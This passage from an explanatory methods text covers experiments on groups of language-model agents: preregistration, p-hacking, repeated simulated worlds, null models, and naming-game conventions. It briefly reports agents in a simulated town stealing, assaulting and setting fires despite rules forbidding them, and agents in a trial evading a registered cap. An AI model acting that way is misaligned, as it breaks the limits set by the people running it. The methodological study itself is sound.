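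The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Below that size, the mean-field theory, which ignores chance, can predict which word is more likely to win, but not how often. Small groups may also favour a different word from large ones. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed this preference, so an experiment with four agents would have wrongly predicted "straight" for larger groups. The reversal that Passaro and colleagues found on sparse networks also strengthened with size, with "he" beating "she" in 71% of runs with 1,000 GPT-4o agents and in all runs with 100,000.

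## Fixing the terms before the experiment

Llama agents can favour one word in small naming games and another in large ones, so a researcher who tries groups of four and groups of eight may see opposite results and could publish either. The researcher also chooses the model, the prompt wording, the temperature (which controls how random the replies are), the parser and the rule for discarding bad replies. Each option may be defensible, but trying several and reporting only the one that worked produces false findings. Psychologists call these choices *researcher degrees of freedom*, and exploiting them to reach a significant result is *p-hacking*.

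If there is no real effect, one test at the 5% level will still find one 5% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent tests will do so 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Running 20 versions of an experiment on people is slow and expensive. Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that running another version with agents takes seconds and costs cents, and that the discarded versions usually go unreported.

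Even the rule for unusable replies can decide a result. In the network where every agent follows three accounts, each sharer causes about $2f(1,3)$ further shares, so a post spreads widely if $f(1,3)$ is above 0.5. Suppose an agent with one sharing contact answers YES 42% of the time, answers NO 38% of the time and refuses to take a position the other 20%. If the researcher counts refusals as NO, each sharer causes 0.84 further shares and the post dies out. If the researcher drops them, each sharer causes 1.05 and the post spreads. Baumann and Starnini repeated the question after a refusal and tossed a coin after five in a row, which here would give about 1.05 or slightly less, depending on how often the agent kept refusing.

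### One experiment in 2,430 versions

Vaccaro used *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, to demonstrate the problem. The experiment crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions. It measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor because of it. For people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

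The results ranged from strongly negative (estimates moved away from the anchor) to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies and report that all of them anchor much as people do, or pick a different set and find no anchoring at all.

Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and between questions, which a good study would report. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. The demonstration measures how much freedom researchers have in making choices, but not how often they abuse it.

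Small changes to a prompt can also alter the results of experiments on agent groups. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which a prompt listed two actions, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Changes to the content or settings, such as the persona, the temperature or the group size, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71, but a researcher can't tell in advance which of these cosmetic changes will matter.

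### What to write down

A *preregistration* is a dated, unchangeable record of a prediction and its test, written before the data exist. Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistering experiments with agents.

The researcher first specifies the exact model. "GPT-4" could mean any of several versions, so the researcher gives the full version identifier and the date of access. For an open-weight model, the researcher gives a hash of the weights file and any quantisation (rounding of the weights to save memory). The researcher also records the temperature, random seeds, token limits and number of retries. For a group, the researcher also has to fix the number of agents, their roles and memory, the network connecting them and the stopping rule.

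Before the experiment, the researcher records the prompts word for word, including system messages and examples. The record also includes how many prompts the researcher tried in pilot runs, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 prompts is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer.

The researcher then names the primary outcome, the statistical test and the *decision rule* for what result will count as success. If a language model scores the replies, the researcher also specifies its version and prompt. The exclusion rules cover refusals and malformed replies, since dropping them, retrying them or counting them as a separate category can give different results.

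Finally, the researcher labels each analysis as *confirmatory* (testing a stated hypothesis) or *exploratory* (looking for new ones). The researcher also lists all checks on other models or prompts in advance and reports the result of every one. Results from three models are much better evidence if only those three were tested than if three more were tested and left out. The template allows plans that depend on a pilot if the researcher states the rule before running it, for example "if accuracy is above 90%, use harder questions". The researcher also states where the raw outputs will be available and attests that data collection has not begun.

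Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that fixing the terms in advance is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Anyone who distrusts the result can rerun it. But a rerun repeats only the version that the researcher published. If the researcher ran 50 versions and published the luckiest, its code may reproduce the result perfectly, but readers still won't know about the other 49.

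### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration protects studies of people because the researcher can't collect the data before recruiting anyone. A released language model is always available, so a researcher can look at the results first and register afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this. The researcher

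1. develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models;
2. registers them, together with a rule for which future models are eligible;
3. waits until a company releases an eligible model;
4. runs the registered procedure on the first such model.

An outsider should be able to apply the eligibility rule to any new model release. The rule might specify certain model families, a maximum price and a maximum rate of invalid replies.

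Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as AI-written or not. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, with the second day lower in calories in about half the pairs. A combination of model and configuration counted as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53% of pairs.

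Across 20 models and 11 configurations, 17 of the 23 hacks in the review task (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 in the diary task (73%). The researchers also registered their own test on 25 March 2026. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

This is better evidence about lucky results than about deliberate tuning. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results reached the 53% line. If reaching it on one model were independent of reaching it on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over, which is close to what happened. In the review task, 12% of usable results were hacks, but 26% of hacks carried over, so some configurations may have biased successive models, and a prompt loaded enough to sway every model would pass the test.

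The protocol has modest drawbacks for studies like these. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. When Thomas and colleagues built diary datasets with a real difference between the days, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

But in both tasks the language model was a measuring instrument. Research on agent societies usually studies the model itself, and models really do behave differently. In Yang's discussions, for example, groups of Claude agents converged while groups of DeepSeek agents stayed divided. A prediction of convergence developed on Claude would have failed when tested on DeepSeek, even though it was true of Claude.

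A researcher with a claim about a single model version can't use the protocol for that claim, but can register two predictions. The first covers the same model with new topics or networks, and the second covers the next eligible model. If only the first succeeds, the claim holds within its original scope but does not extend to the new model.

### Proving the date

Readers also need evidence that the registration came before the results. Many kinds of evidence rely on a *hash*, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash.

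| Record | What outsiders can check | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted | An independent organisation received this text on this date | That the researcher had not already run the experiment |
| Public commit history, a project's log of changes | The order of the published versions, and the upload date if the host recorded it | That the dates are genuine, since they come from the author's computer and the author can rewrite the log before publishing it |
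| Trusted timestamp | An independent service signed the file's hash at this time | That the author did not also stamp other predictions and keep them secret |
| Hash of a local file | The file matches the hash | When the author made either of them, unless someone else received the hash at the time |

Registries also have the problem that researchers can secretly file rival predictions. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. The kind of entry also matters, because a public date doesn't show that an entry is a frozen registration. Bin Tareaf's OSF deposit has a public date but was not one.

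Several projects rely on their own commit histories as evidence that their predictions came before their results. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) had a program to block publication of any result without an earlier registration, but it was never connected, so only the commit dates support the claim of pre-registration. For *Coverage, Not Credit* (2026), in which 19 of 28 scored predictions came true, reviewers received a list of hashes and dates, and the full history is to become public only after the review. Itkin committed predictions and results together, so the order can't be determined from the log or from his later public deposit.

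The prediction with the weakest proof of date in the table failed. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, predicted from single-agent measurements that a group of 32 agents could no longer settle on a wrong answer once agents read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. He recorded the prediction in a local file with a hash, which he acknowledges is not an independent registry. In the experiment, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point. The weak proof of date matters less here, because people have little reason to backdate a prediction that went wrong.

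None of the four records proves that the data did not already exist. Registering a prediction about an unreleased model comes closest, because the model's release date is public and only people with early access could have run the experiment before then.

### Changing the plan

Pilots often expose faults in a plan. The experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) depended on agents reading a message from a teammate. In the first pilot, none of the 36 Claude and GPT agents read it, because the notice arrived after they had decided to submit their work. The researchers changed the timing before the main run and published a table that gives the registered text, the new text and the reason for each change.

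An amendment does no harm if it is dated, is made before the data it affects are collected, and leaves the old version available. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) describes a registered cap on repeat orders that the researchers withdrew before the main run. In trial runs, agents had evaded the cap by proposing new names, most of them non-viable.

Any data that prompted an amendment must stay out of the final test. Ni and Zou, for example, changed their rules using only development questions, which they kept separate from the test questions.

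A change that follows a registered rule can still weaken a study. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), the researchers dropped an agent from another company because the failure they were studying occurred in none of its 120 pilot episodes. Their stopping rule required this, but they still reported it as a deviation because it halved the experiment and left no test on an independent model.

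After seeing the results, the researcher cannot change the original verdict. The researcher may add analyses but has to label them exploratory, and has to test any revised prediction in new worlds. If someone finds a bug, the researcher should correct it in every world, including those that supported the claim, and report the verdict before and after the correction.

A registration can also specify what happens if the experiment goes wrong. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), one round failed a registered check, which made it inconclusive and ruled out any hypothesis tests, but the scoring program had already run them. The paper reports all the test results, labels them exploratory and declares the deviation, so nobody could suspect that only the favourable results were published.

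### A registration for the three-account network

The earlier mean-field calculation for the police post predicted a final share of 2.3% when 1% of agents are seeds. The acceptance band has to allow for error in that prediction. With 200 queries, the 95% interval for $f(1,3) = 0.23$ is 0.17 to 0.29. Repeating the calculation with the endpoints of this interval gives final shares of 1.8% and 3.1%, which are the limits of the band. The calculation also uses an invented value of 0.9 for $f(2,3)$, which a real author would have to measure before registering.

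| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The post "The police should be defunded" will reach a mean final share of 1.8% to 3.1% of agents |
| Model | mistral:7b, temperature 0.3, hash of the weights file attached |
| Prompt | The one used by Baumann and Starnini, attached word for word |
| Group | 1,000 agents without memory, each with three random two-way links; a new network and ten random seeds in every world |
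| Procedure | The program asks an agent once for each additional sharer among its contacts; sharing is permanent; a world ends after a round with no new sharers |
| Pilot history | No other prompts or models; five worlds to check the software, excluded from the test |
| Outcome | Share of agents who have shared at the end, including seeds, averaged over 100 worlds |
| Unusable replies | Ask again; after five in a row, toss a coin |
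| Supported | The 95% interval for the mean lies wholly inside the band |
| Refuted | The interval lies wholly outside the band |
| Undecided | The interval crosses a limit of the band, or coin tosses settle more than 5% of decisions |
| Exploratory | The gun post; a prompt that lists NO before YES |
| Scope | This model, prompt, post, network type and group size |
| Deadline | If any worlds are incomplete on 31 January 2027, the author withdraws the claim |

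A run that fails the check on coin tosses is undecided, regardless of where the interval lies. If the post did not spread at all, the final share would be 1.0% (the seeds alone), and the claim would be refuted.

If the prediction is right, 100 worlds should determine the mean to within about 0.1 percentage points, so almost all of the band's width comes from uncertainty about $f(1,3)$. Running more worlds would therefore not make the test stricter. Measuring $f(1,3)$ with 2,000 queries instead of 200 would make it stricter by narrowing the band to about 2.1% to 2.5%.

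### Exploration and bad measures

Vaccaro argues that researchers who preregister may still explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. This is a reply to the objection that preregistration discourages exploration, which has led to some of the field's most interesting findings. The requirement is easier to meet in agent research than in most fields, because a researcher who notices something odd in one set of worlds can register a prediction and test it in another set the same week.

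After his prediction failed, Fukushima looked for what the theory was missing and found that the wording of a claim biases an agent's answer before it reads any messages. When he included each claim's bias, the same calculation reproduced the outcomes. On a second model, predictions based on eight claims matched the results in 15 of 16 conditions.

The objection is stronger for open-ended societies, where a prediction registered early will probably be trivial and the researcher would do better to explore first.

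Preregistration also can't fix a badly chosen measure. Itkin gives an example from EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model agents decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The EconAgent paper reports that the simulation reproduces Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall as unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin replaced the agents' work decisions with coin tosses and got −0.998. Output in this simulation depends almost entirely on the number of agents at work, so the correlation appears whatever the agents are like.

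A researcher could have registered that correlation in advance, with a narrow acceptance band and an independent timestamp, and the experiment would have confirmed it without testing anything about language models. To avoid this, the researcher can run the simulation with coin-tossing agents before registering a prediction, and drop any outcome those agents reproduce.

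## Repeating the experiment and comparing it with chance

In the registration for the police post, the result is an average over 100 worlds, even though each world contains 1,000 agents. Agents in the same world react to what others have done, so they are not 1,000 independent observations. If an early sharer happens to persuade a neighbour, that neighbour may persuade others, so one chance event can add many sharers to a world.

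In the letter game, a chance match in the first few meetings may have led all the agents to settle on J. The ten final replies of J would then be the result of one accident rather than ten separate pieces of evidence that agents prefer J. Deepak Akkil, one of the creators of a simulated town called Emergence World, told the magazine Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way.

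An experimenter should therefore use the number of worlds as the sample size. Worlds are independent only if nothing passes between them, so they can't share a memory store or a message board. It also helps to alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, since an unannounced change to the model then affects both.

### Music Lab

Sociologists had already run experiments with parallel worlds of people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited more than 14,000 people to a website called Music Lab, where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs, and the others to one of eight worlds, where they also saw how often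 earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another. Songs that were popular with the independent visitors rarely did badly, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Someone who saw only one world's chart, based on hundreds of listeners, might have concluded that the winner was simply the best song.

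The charts would vary somewhat even if nobody influenced anybody. To measure this variation, the researchers split the independent visitors at random into two groups and compared each song's share of downloads. The shares differed more between the eight worlds than between these two groups. The worlds diverged further when the site listed songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices more prominent.

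### How many worlds are enough?

An event with probability $p$ in each world is absent from all of $n$ worlds with probability $(1-p)^n$, as in the earlier calculation for absence claims. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If only one world is run and the event does not occur, the upper limit on its probability is 95%, so one peaceful world is compatible with violence in 19 out of 20. Ten worlds without the event lower the limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Likewise, if the event occurs in all ten worlds, its probability could still be as low as 74%.

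Other claims are about an average over agents, such as their mean opinion at the end. How much a world contributes then depends on the *within-world correlation* $\rho$, which is 0 if agents from the same world are no more alike than agents from different worlds, and 1 if all agents in a world are identical. For $W$ worlds of $m$ agents each, the equivalent number of independent agents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Wm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

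With ten worlds of 50 agents and a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, the effective sample size is $500/5.9 \approx 85$. Doubling the number of agents in each world raises it only to 92, but doubling the number of worlds raises it to 169. Ten worlds with this correlation can never provide more information than 100 independent agents, however large the groups. Estimating $\rho$ takes at least two worlds, because it requires comparing them. If the outcome describes the whole group, such as whether it agreed on a word, each world counts as one observation.

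To compare two conditions, the experimenter needs enough worlds in each to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. This chance is called *power*, and a common target is 80%. If an outcome occurs with probability $p_1$ in one condition and $p_2$ in the other, with average $\bar p$, the number of worlds per condition for a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

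Distinguishing an outcome that occurs in 50% of worlds from one that occurs in 90% takes about 20 worlds per condition, or about 25 with an exact test, which is safer for small samples. With only ten per condition, the experiment would miss the difference about half the time. Smaller differences require many more worlds. Distinguishing 50% from 70% takes 93 per condition, and 50% from 60% takes 387.

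### Ten runs of one society

Few researchers have repeated an experiment on an open-ended agent society even ten times. The experiment in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* is an exception. Its 50 agents ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and each had a short biography and a memory it wrote itself. They had no task and could post on a public feed, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing. A program woke any agent that had been idle for 30 minutes.

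The researchers started all ten worlds with the same biographies, empty memories and schedules. They kept the model's weights fixed but let its random draws vary, so the worlds could diverge only through chance and its consequences. At intervals they copied every agent and gave personality tests to the copies, so the testing could not affect the worlds. The ten runs took about 700 hours in total.

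In every world, agents first contacted many others and then settled into a small number of lasting pairs. A pair counted as lasting if the two agents were in contact in at least seven consecutive hours. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs met this definition.

The researchers classed 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour as stable. Their criterion was lenient, because a measure passed if the ratio of its standard deviation across worlds to its mean was below 0.71. A measure with a mean of 10 could typically vary between 3 and 17 and still pass. Among the 31 stable measures that the researchers plotted, however, the median ratio was only 0.17 and the highest was 0.46.

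The five measures that failed, such as agents' preference for others from their own region, had means close to zero. A measure like that fails this criterion even if it hardly varies, so the failures do not necessarily indicate erratic behaviour. An acceptance band in the measure's own units would avoid this problem.

### Do the same pairs form again?

The number of lasting pairs can be stable even if different agents pair up each time. Some pairs will recur by chance, so the researchers needed a null model to calculate how many to expect. To build one, a researcher keeps the features of the data that could produce the result without the claimed mechanism, randomises the rest, and calculates the result again.

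The simplest null model here is uniform chance, in which every pair has the same 6.6% probability of lasting in each world. Under this model, a given pair has a 0.29% probability of lasting in four or more of the ten worlds. The expected number is therefore 3.5 of the 1,225 pairs, but the researchers found 23.

But some agents are more sociable than others. If two sociable agents have a 25% probability of forming a lasting pair in each world, they will do so in at least four worlds 22% of the time, even if they have no particular affinity for each other. The researchers therefore built a second null model that preserves each agent's number of lasting partners. It takes two lasting pairs from one world, A–B and C–D, and exchanges partners to give A–D and C–B. After many exchanges, each agent's partners are random. The researchers repeated this whole process 400 times for each world.

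| Pairs that lasted in at least | Observed | Expected from uniform chance | Expected if sociability is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 worlds | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Sociability alone accounts for 53 of the 56 pairs that lasted in at least three worlds, so these pairs look like strong evidence of affinity only when the null model is uniform chance. The number of pairs that lasted in at least four worlds is more than six times what uniform chance predicts, and 1.9 times what the null model based on sociability predicts. The smaller excess is still unlikely to be luck, since the probability of one that large under the sociability model is below 1 in 400.

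The effect is also small in absolute terms. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, only about 11 more than expected lasted in four or more. A lasting pair is defined here as one that lasts seven consecutive hours. The excess is present for every threshold from five to ten hours but disappears at four.

Even the second null model may be too weak. All ten worlds began with the same schedule, so two agents might keep pairing up because they tend to be active at the same time. A null model that also preserved each agent's active hours could test this.

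Another finding in the same study also depends on the comparison. The researchers measured the emotions and traits that agents expressed in their first two hours of contact. Pairs whose expression was both similar and unusually strong were about 1.3 times as likely as average to last. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to nine worlds and used it to predict which pairs would last in the tenth. Given one pair that lasted and one that did not, the model identified the lasting pair 65% of the time using expression, compared with 55% using the similarity of the agents' biographies. But it was correct 75% of the time using the number of messages the pair exchanged in those two hours and the agents' earlier activity, and adding expression barely improved on that.

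### Agents that do not interact

Neither null model for pairs removes interaction itself. To test whether interaction caused an outcome, the researcher has to run the agents without it, as with Music Lab's independent visitors or the control worlds for the polarisation claim. These runs also help to measure the model's prior, which is the answer it would give without interaction.

A researcher who has run several worlds can also compare the real groups with *surrogate groups*, without running any more worlds. A surrogate group consists of one agent from each of several worlds, so its members have been through the same kind of experience but have never met. Suppose that half of the worlds in the letter game end with everyone choosing J and half with everyone choosing F. A surrogate group of ten would then be unanimous only about 0.2% of the time, so the unanimity of the real groups must come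 from their members' shared history.

If every world ended in J, surrogate groups would be unanimous too. This could happen because interaction always leads to J or because agents prefer J from the start, and only a comparison with the isolated agents could distinguish the two explanations.

### Results that did not carry over

The original researchers repeated the ten-world study with other models and other collections of biographies. In ten worlds run with Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more. The null model that preserves sociability predicted 1.9 such pairs, and an effect as strong as the original would have produced about 3.7. With an effect that strong, the chance of finding none would have been about 2%.

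The researchers also ran five worlds with each of three other collections of biographies, this time using the original model, and found no excess of recurring pairs. This is weaker evidence, because they typically could not detect the effect even in random sets of five drawn from the original ten worlds. But all three collections had fewer recurring pairs than the null model predicted, whereas the random sets had more than it predicted on average, so the effect is probably weaker or absent with these biographies.

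For some models, there is little point in asking whether the same pairs recur, because most would recur by chance. Agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had lasting contact with an average of 39 of the 49 other agents.

The finding about first contact shows how misleading one world can be. In the first Llama 4 Scout world, pairs that expressed similar and strong emotions were 1.39 times as likely as average to last, compared with 1.29 times in the original worlds. That world alone would have looked like a successful replication, but after nine more worlds the average was 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The effect also appeared in a world run with GLM-4.5-Air, but there is only one such world.

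Repeating worlds measures how much of a result is due to luck for a given model and set of biographies. Testing a claim about language models in general requires several models, because ten worlds run on one model count as a single case.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents had to obtain energy to stay alive. They could pass laws by vote, and they could also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. Four of the five worlds each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. All five had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*.

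| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

Journalists read the table as a comparison of models. The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) called Claude the safest, and the headline of NDTV's *What Happens When AI Runs Society?* was about Grok's extinction. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* described Claude as the star student.

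Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models, and Emergence AI adds that it is not making causal claims about them. But the paper also encourages the journalists' reading by stating, in its definition of the crime measure, that if one world has many crimes although every world has the same rules, the cause is the model and not the environment.

Different endings are weak evidence by themselves that the models caused the differences. If all five worlds had run on the same model, and each had a 50% chance of dying out, they would all have ended the same way only about 6% of the time. We need to know how much worlds with the same model differ from one another.

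Akkil and colleagues have some evidence that their results repeat. They write that they ran each configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied but the overall behaviour was consistent. They present one "representative" run per configuration and release logs only for those runs. Their descriptions of the set-up, results and limitations do not include the number of runs or the rule for choosing the representative one.

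The missing number matters because a clean split between a few worlds can occur by chance. If Claude agents survived in all three of their worlds and Grok agents died out in all three of theirs, the result would look decisive. But if the model made no difference and half of the six worlds died out, a split that clean would still occur 10% of the time. With four worlds each, it would occur about 3% of the time. An experimenter comparing every pair of the five configurations, and correcting for making ten comparisons, would need at least six worlds of each.

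The meaning of "consistent" is also unclear. The authors assigned each world to a category themselves, using a qualitative rubric. They labelled the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", which the rubric defines as having an intact population, although all ten agents had died. The rubric classes a world with fewer than half of its agents left as a collapse, which would include both this world and the mixed one. If the published runs fit their categories this loosely, a report that the unpublished runs belong to the same categories is hard to interpret.

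Running one world per condition can show that an outcome is possible. Under these rules, ten Grok agents can die out within four days, and ten Claude agents can get through 15 days without a recorded crime. The Grok and Gemini worlds also show that the rules are not enough to prevent crime. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0 and 683 crimes, so the models probably differ. But the published data do not show how large or reliable the difference is.

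For the same reason, we can infer little from the Claude world about how often such worlds stay free of crime. With one world, the upper limit on the probability that a world has crime is 95%. We can't treat each action as a separate trial, because an agent's actions depend on what the other agents do. Kade, one of the Claude agents, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions, which would put the upper limit at only 0.16% per action if the actions were independent. But in the mixed world, where Kade also ran on Claude, Kade stole twice from an agent called Flora after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice.

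The mixed world's crimes are similarly hard to attribute to a model. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, fewer than the company's 352. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237, while the third Gemini agent committed three. SAN reports that Flora and Mira had declared themselves romantic partners and reinforced each other's behaviour. The Gemini agents' high total may therefore be largely due to this one relationship rather than a general tendency of Gemini agents.

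Akkil and colleagues also found that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a Grok-only world but 0.4% in a mixed world, and they suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. But the mixed world had three Grok agents and the Grok-only world had ten, and those three had only some of the ten roles. To test the explanation, an experimenter could run about 20 mixed worlds, vary which roles each model has, and compare Grok's average rate of rule-breaking per world with its average in about 20 Grok-only worlds.

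## Separating interaction from what the model already believed

Repeated worlds show how reliable a result is, but a reliable result can still be an *artefact*, produced by the model's prior, the prompt or the measurement rather than by interaction among the agents. If all 50 groups conclude that the Earth is round, the result is repeatable, but every agent would probably have said the same before the discussion began.

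### Rival explanations and their controls

Suppose all the agents in the letter game end up choosing J, and a researcher claims they formed a convention. The model may instead simply prefer J. It may be reproducing a published outcome from similar experiments in its training data. A phrase in the prompt may ask for agreement. Or the agents may go along with any text they see, whether or not it comes from another agent. Controls could expose each of these explanations.

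| Rival explanation | Control | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|
| A shared model prior | Isolated agents, randomised starts, meaningless labels | Agents give the same answer alone, or groups end there wherever they start |
| Recall of a published experiment | Altered payoffs, an unfamiliar game | Groups reproduce the published outcome even when the payoffs no longer reward it |
| A prompt that asks for the outcome | Remove the sentence, or reverse it | The pattern disappears or turns round |
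| Agreement with whatever is shown | Shuffled messages, or a number with no source | Agents move as far as they do in response to real peers |

Replacing the labels F and J with meaningless strings such as XtmT2C and hsa1P6 removes any preference for a familiar letter. It is a weaker control for recall, because a model can still recognise the game from its rules.

To shuffle messages, the researcher replaces the messages each agent would get from its own group with messages from another world. These are just as plausible, but their senders are not responding to this agent. A simpler control is to show the agent a number that no agent sent. Such a number moved Yang's agents about as much as a neighbour's opinion did.

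This last rival explanation weakens only some claims. Agents that follow any number in their prompts will still converge when those numbers come from one another, so the convergence is a real effect of interaction. The control is needed when the claim is that agents persuade each other or treat each other as peers.

### Twenty-four agents and ten names

The letter game is a simplified version of an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They ran groups of 24 agents on each of four models. At each step, a program picked two agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five meetings and described a game between two players, without mentioning a larger group. The program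 shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so a preference for the first item could not become a convention.

Groups on all four models reached consensus, and on three of them they did so at about the same speed. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

The whole-alphabet groups settled on A, but single Llama 3 agents with no memory already preferred A overwhelmingly. Their prior is therefore enough to explain which letter won. To remove this explanation, Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for names between which a fresh agent was indifferent. With only the letters Q and M, fresh agents on all four models chose each letter about half of the time, but the groups did not:

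| Model | Fresh agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In Llama 3.1, this *collective bias* emerged from how agents responded to their early meetings. An agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Agents still favored neither letter at the second meeting, but an asymmetry appeared at the third. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M with probability 0.85. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q with probability only 0.45. Such differences give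 M a small lead, which later meetings reinforce until the group settles on M.

The single agent therefore does have the bias, but only in how it responds to certain histories. "Unbiased" here means that an agent has no preference before its first meeting. An experimenter who tests isolated agents only with empty memories will miss this bias.

Among Llama 3 agents given other pairs of names, X beat Y in all 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in all 40, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. Flint Ashery and colleagues count the last pair as another case of collective bias, but 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. They would split at least as unevenly as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

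The weak result for F and J is the better evidence that the agents influenced one another, because agents following a shared prior would have picked the same letter in nearly every world.

The last two columns of the table come from a test of how firmly a convention holds. Each group started in complete agreement on one letter, and the researchers then introduced *committed agents*, which always choose the other. They counted the convention as overturned once 95% of recent meetings were matches. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, whereas Llama 2 groups gave up M only when two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Each threshold is based on ten runs, except the one for Llama 3, which is based on three runs with agents that had a shorter memory.

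Several predictions were at risk in these experiments:

- **Consensus.** The groups could have remained divided, as Llama groups later did over the words "less" and "more". They agreed.
- **Equal chances.** The standard theory of naming games implies that equivalent names win equally often. This clearly failed for the three Llama models.
- **Critical mass.** Earlier theoretical models put the minority needed to overturn a convention at between 10% and 40% of the group, and an experiment with people found about 25%. Only three of the eight thresholds in the table lie between 10% and 40%.

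### The data-leakage objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions were spontaneous. After a match, the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matching one, and one of their objections is that this makes further matches trivial. But in the measurements of Llama 3.1 agents, both letters remained available after a match, and the agents still repeated the successful one 99.4% of the time, so the model's own tendency seems enough to explain the repetition.

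Their main objection is that the training data include decades of research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the set-up by showing the rules to 14 models and asking each one, ten times, which theory the game resembled, what the best move was after a match and how the game would converge "globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final convergence. The agents might therefore be organising themselves or reproducing what they learned about such games in training, and the observed behaviour would look the same either way.

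Barrie and Törnberg's May 2025 abstract makes the stronger claim that leakage explains the results better. The questions to the models don't establish this, because they show only that a model can describe the game when asked, not whether it uses that knowledge while playing.

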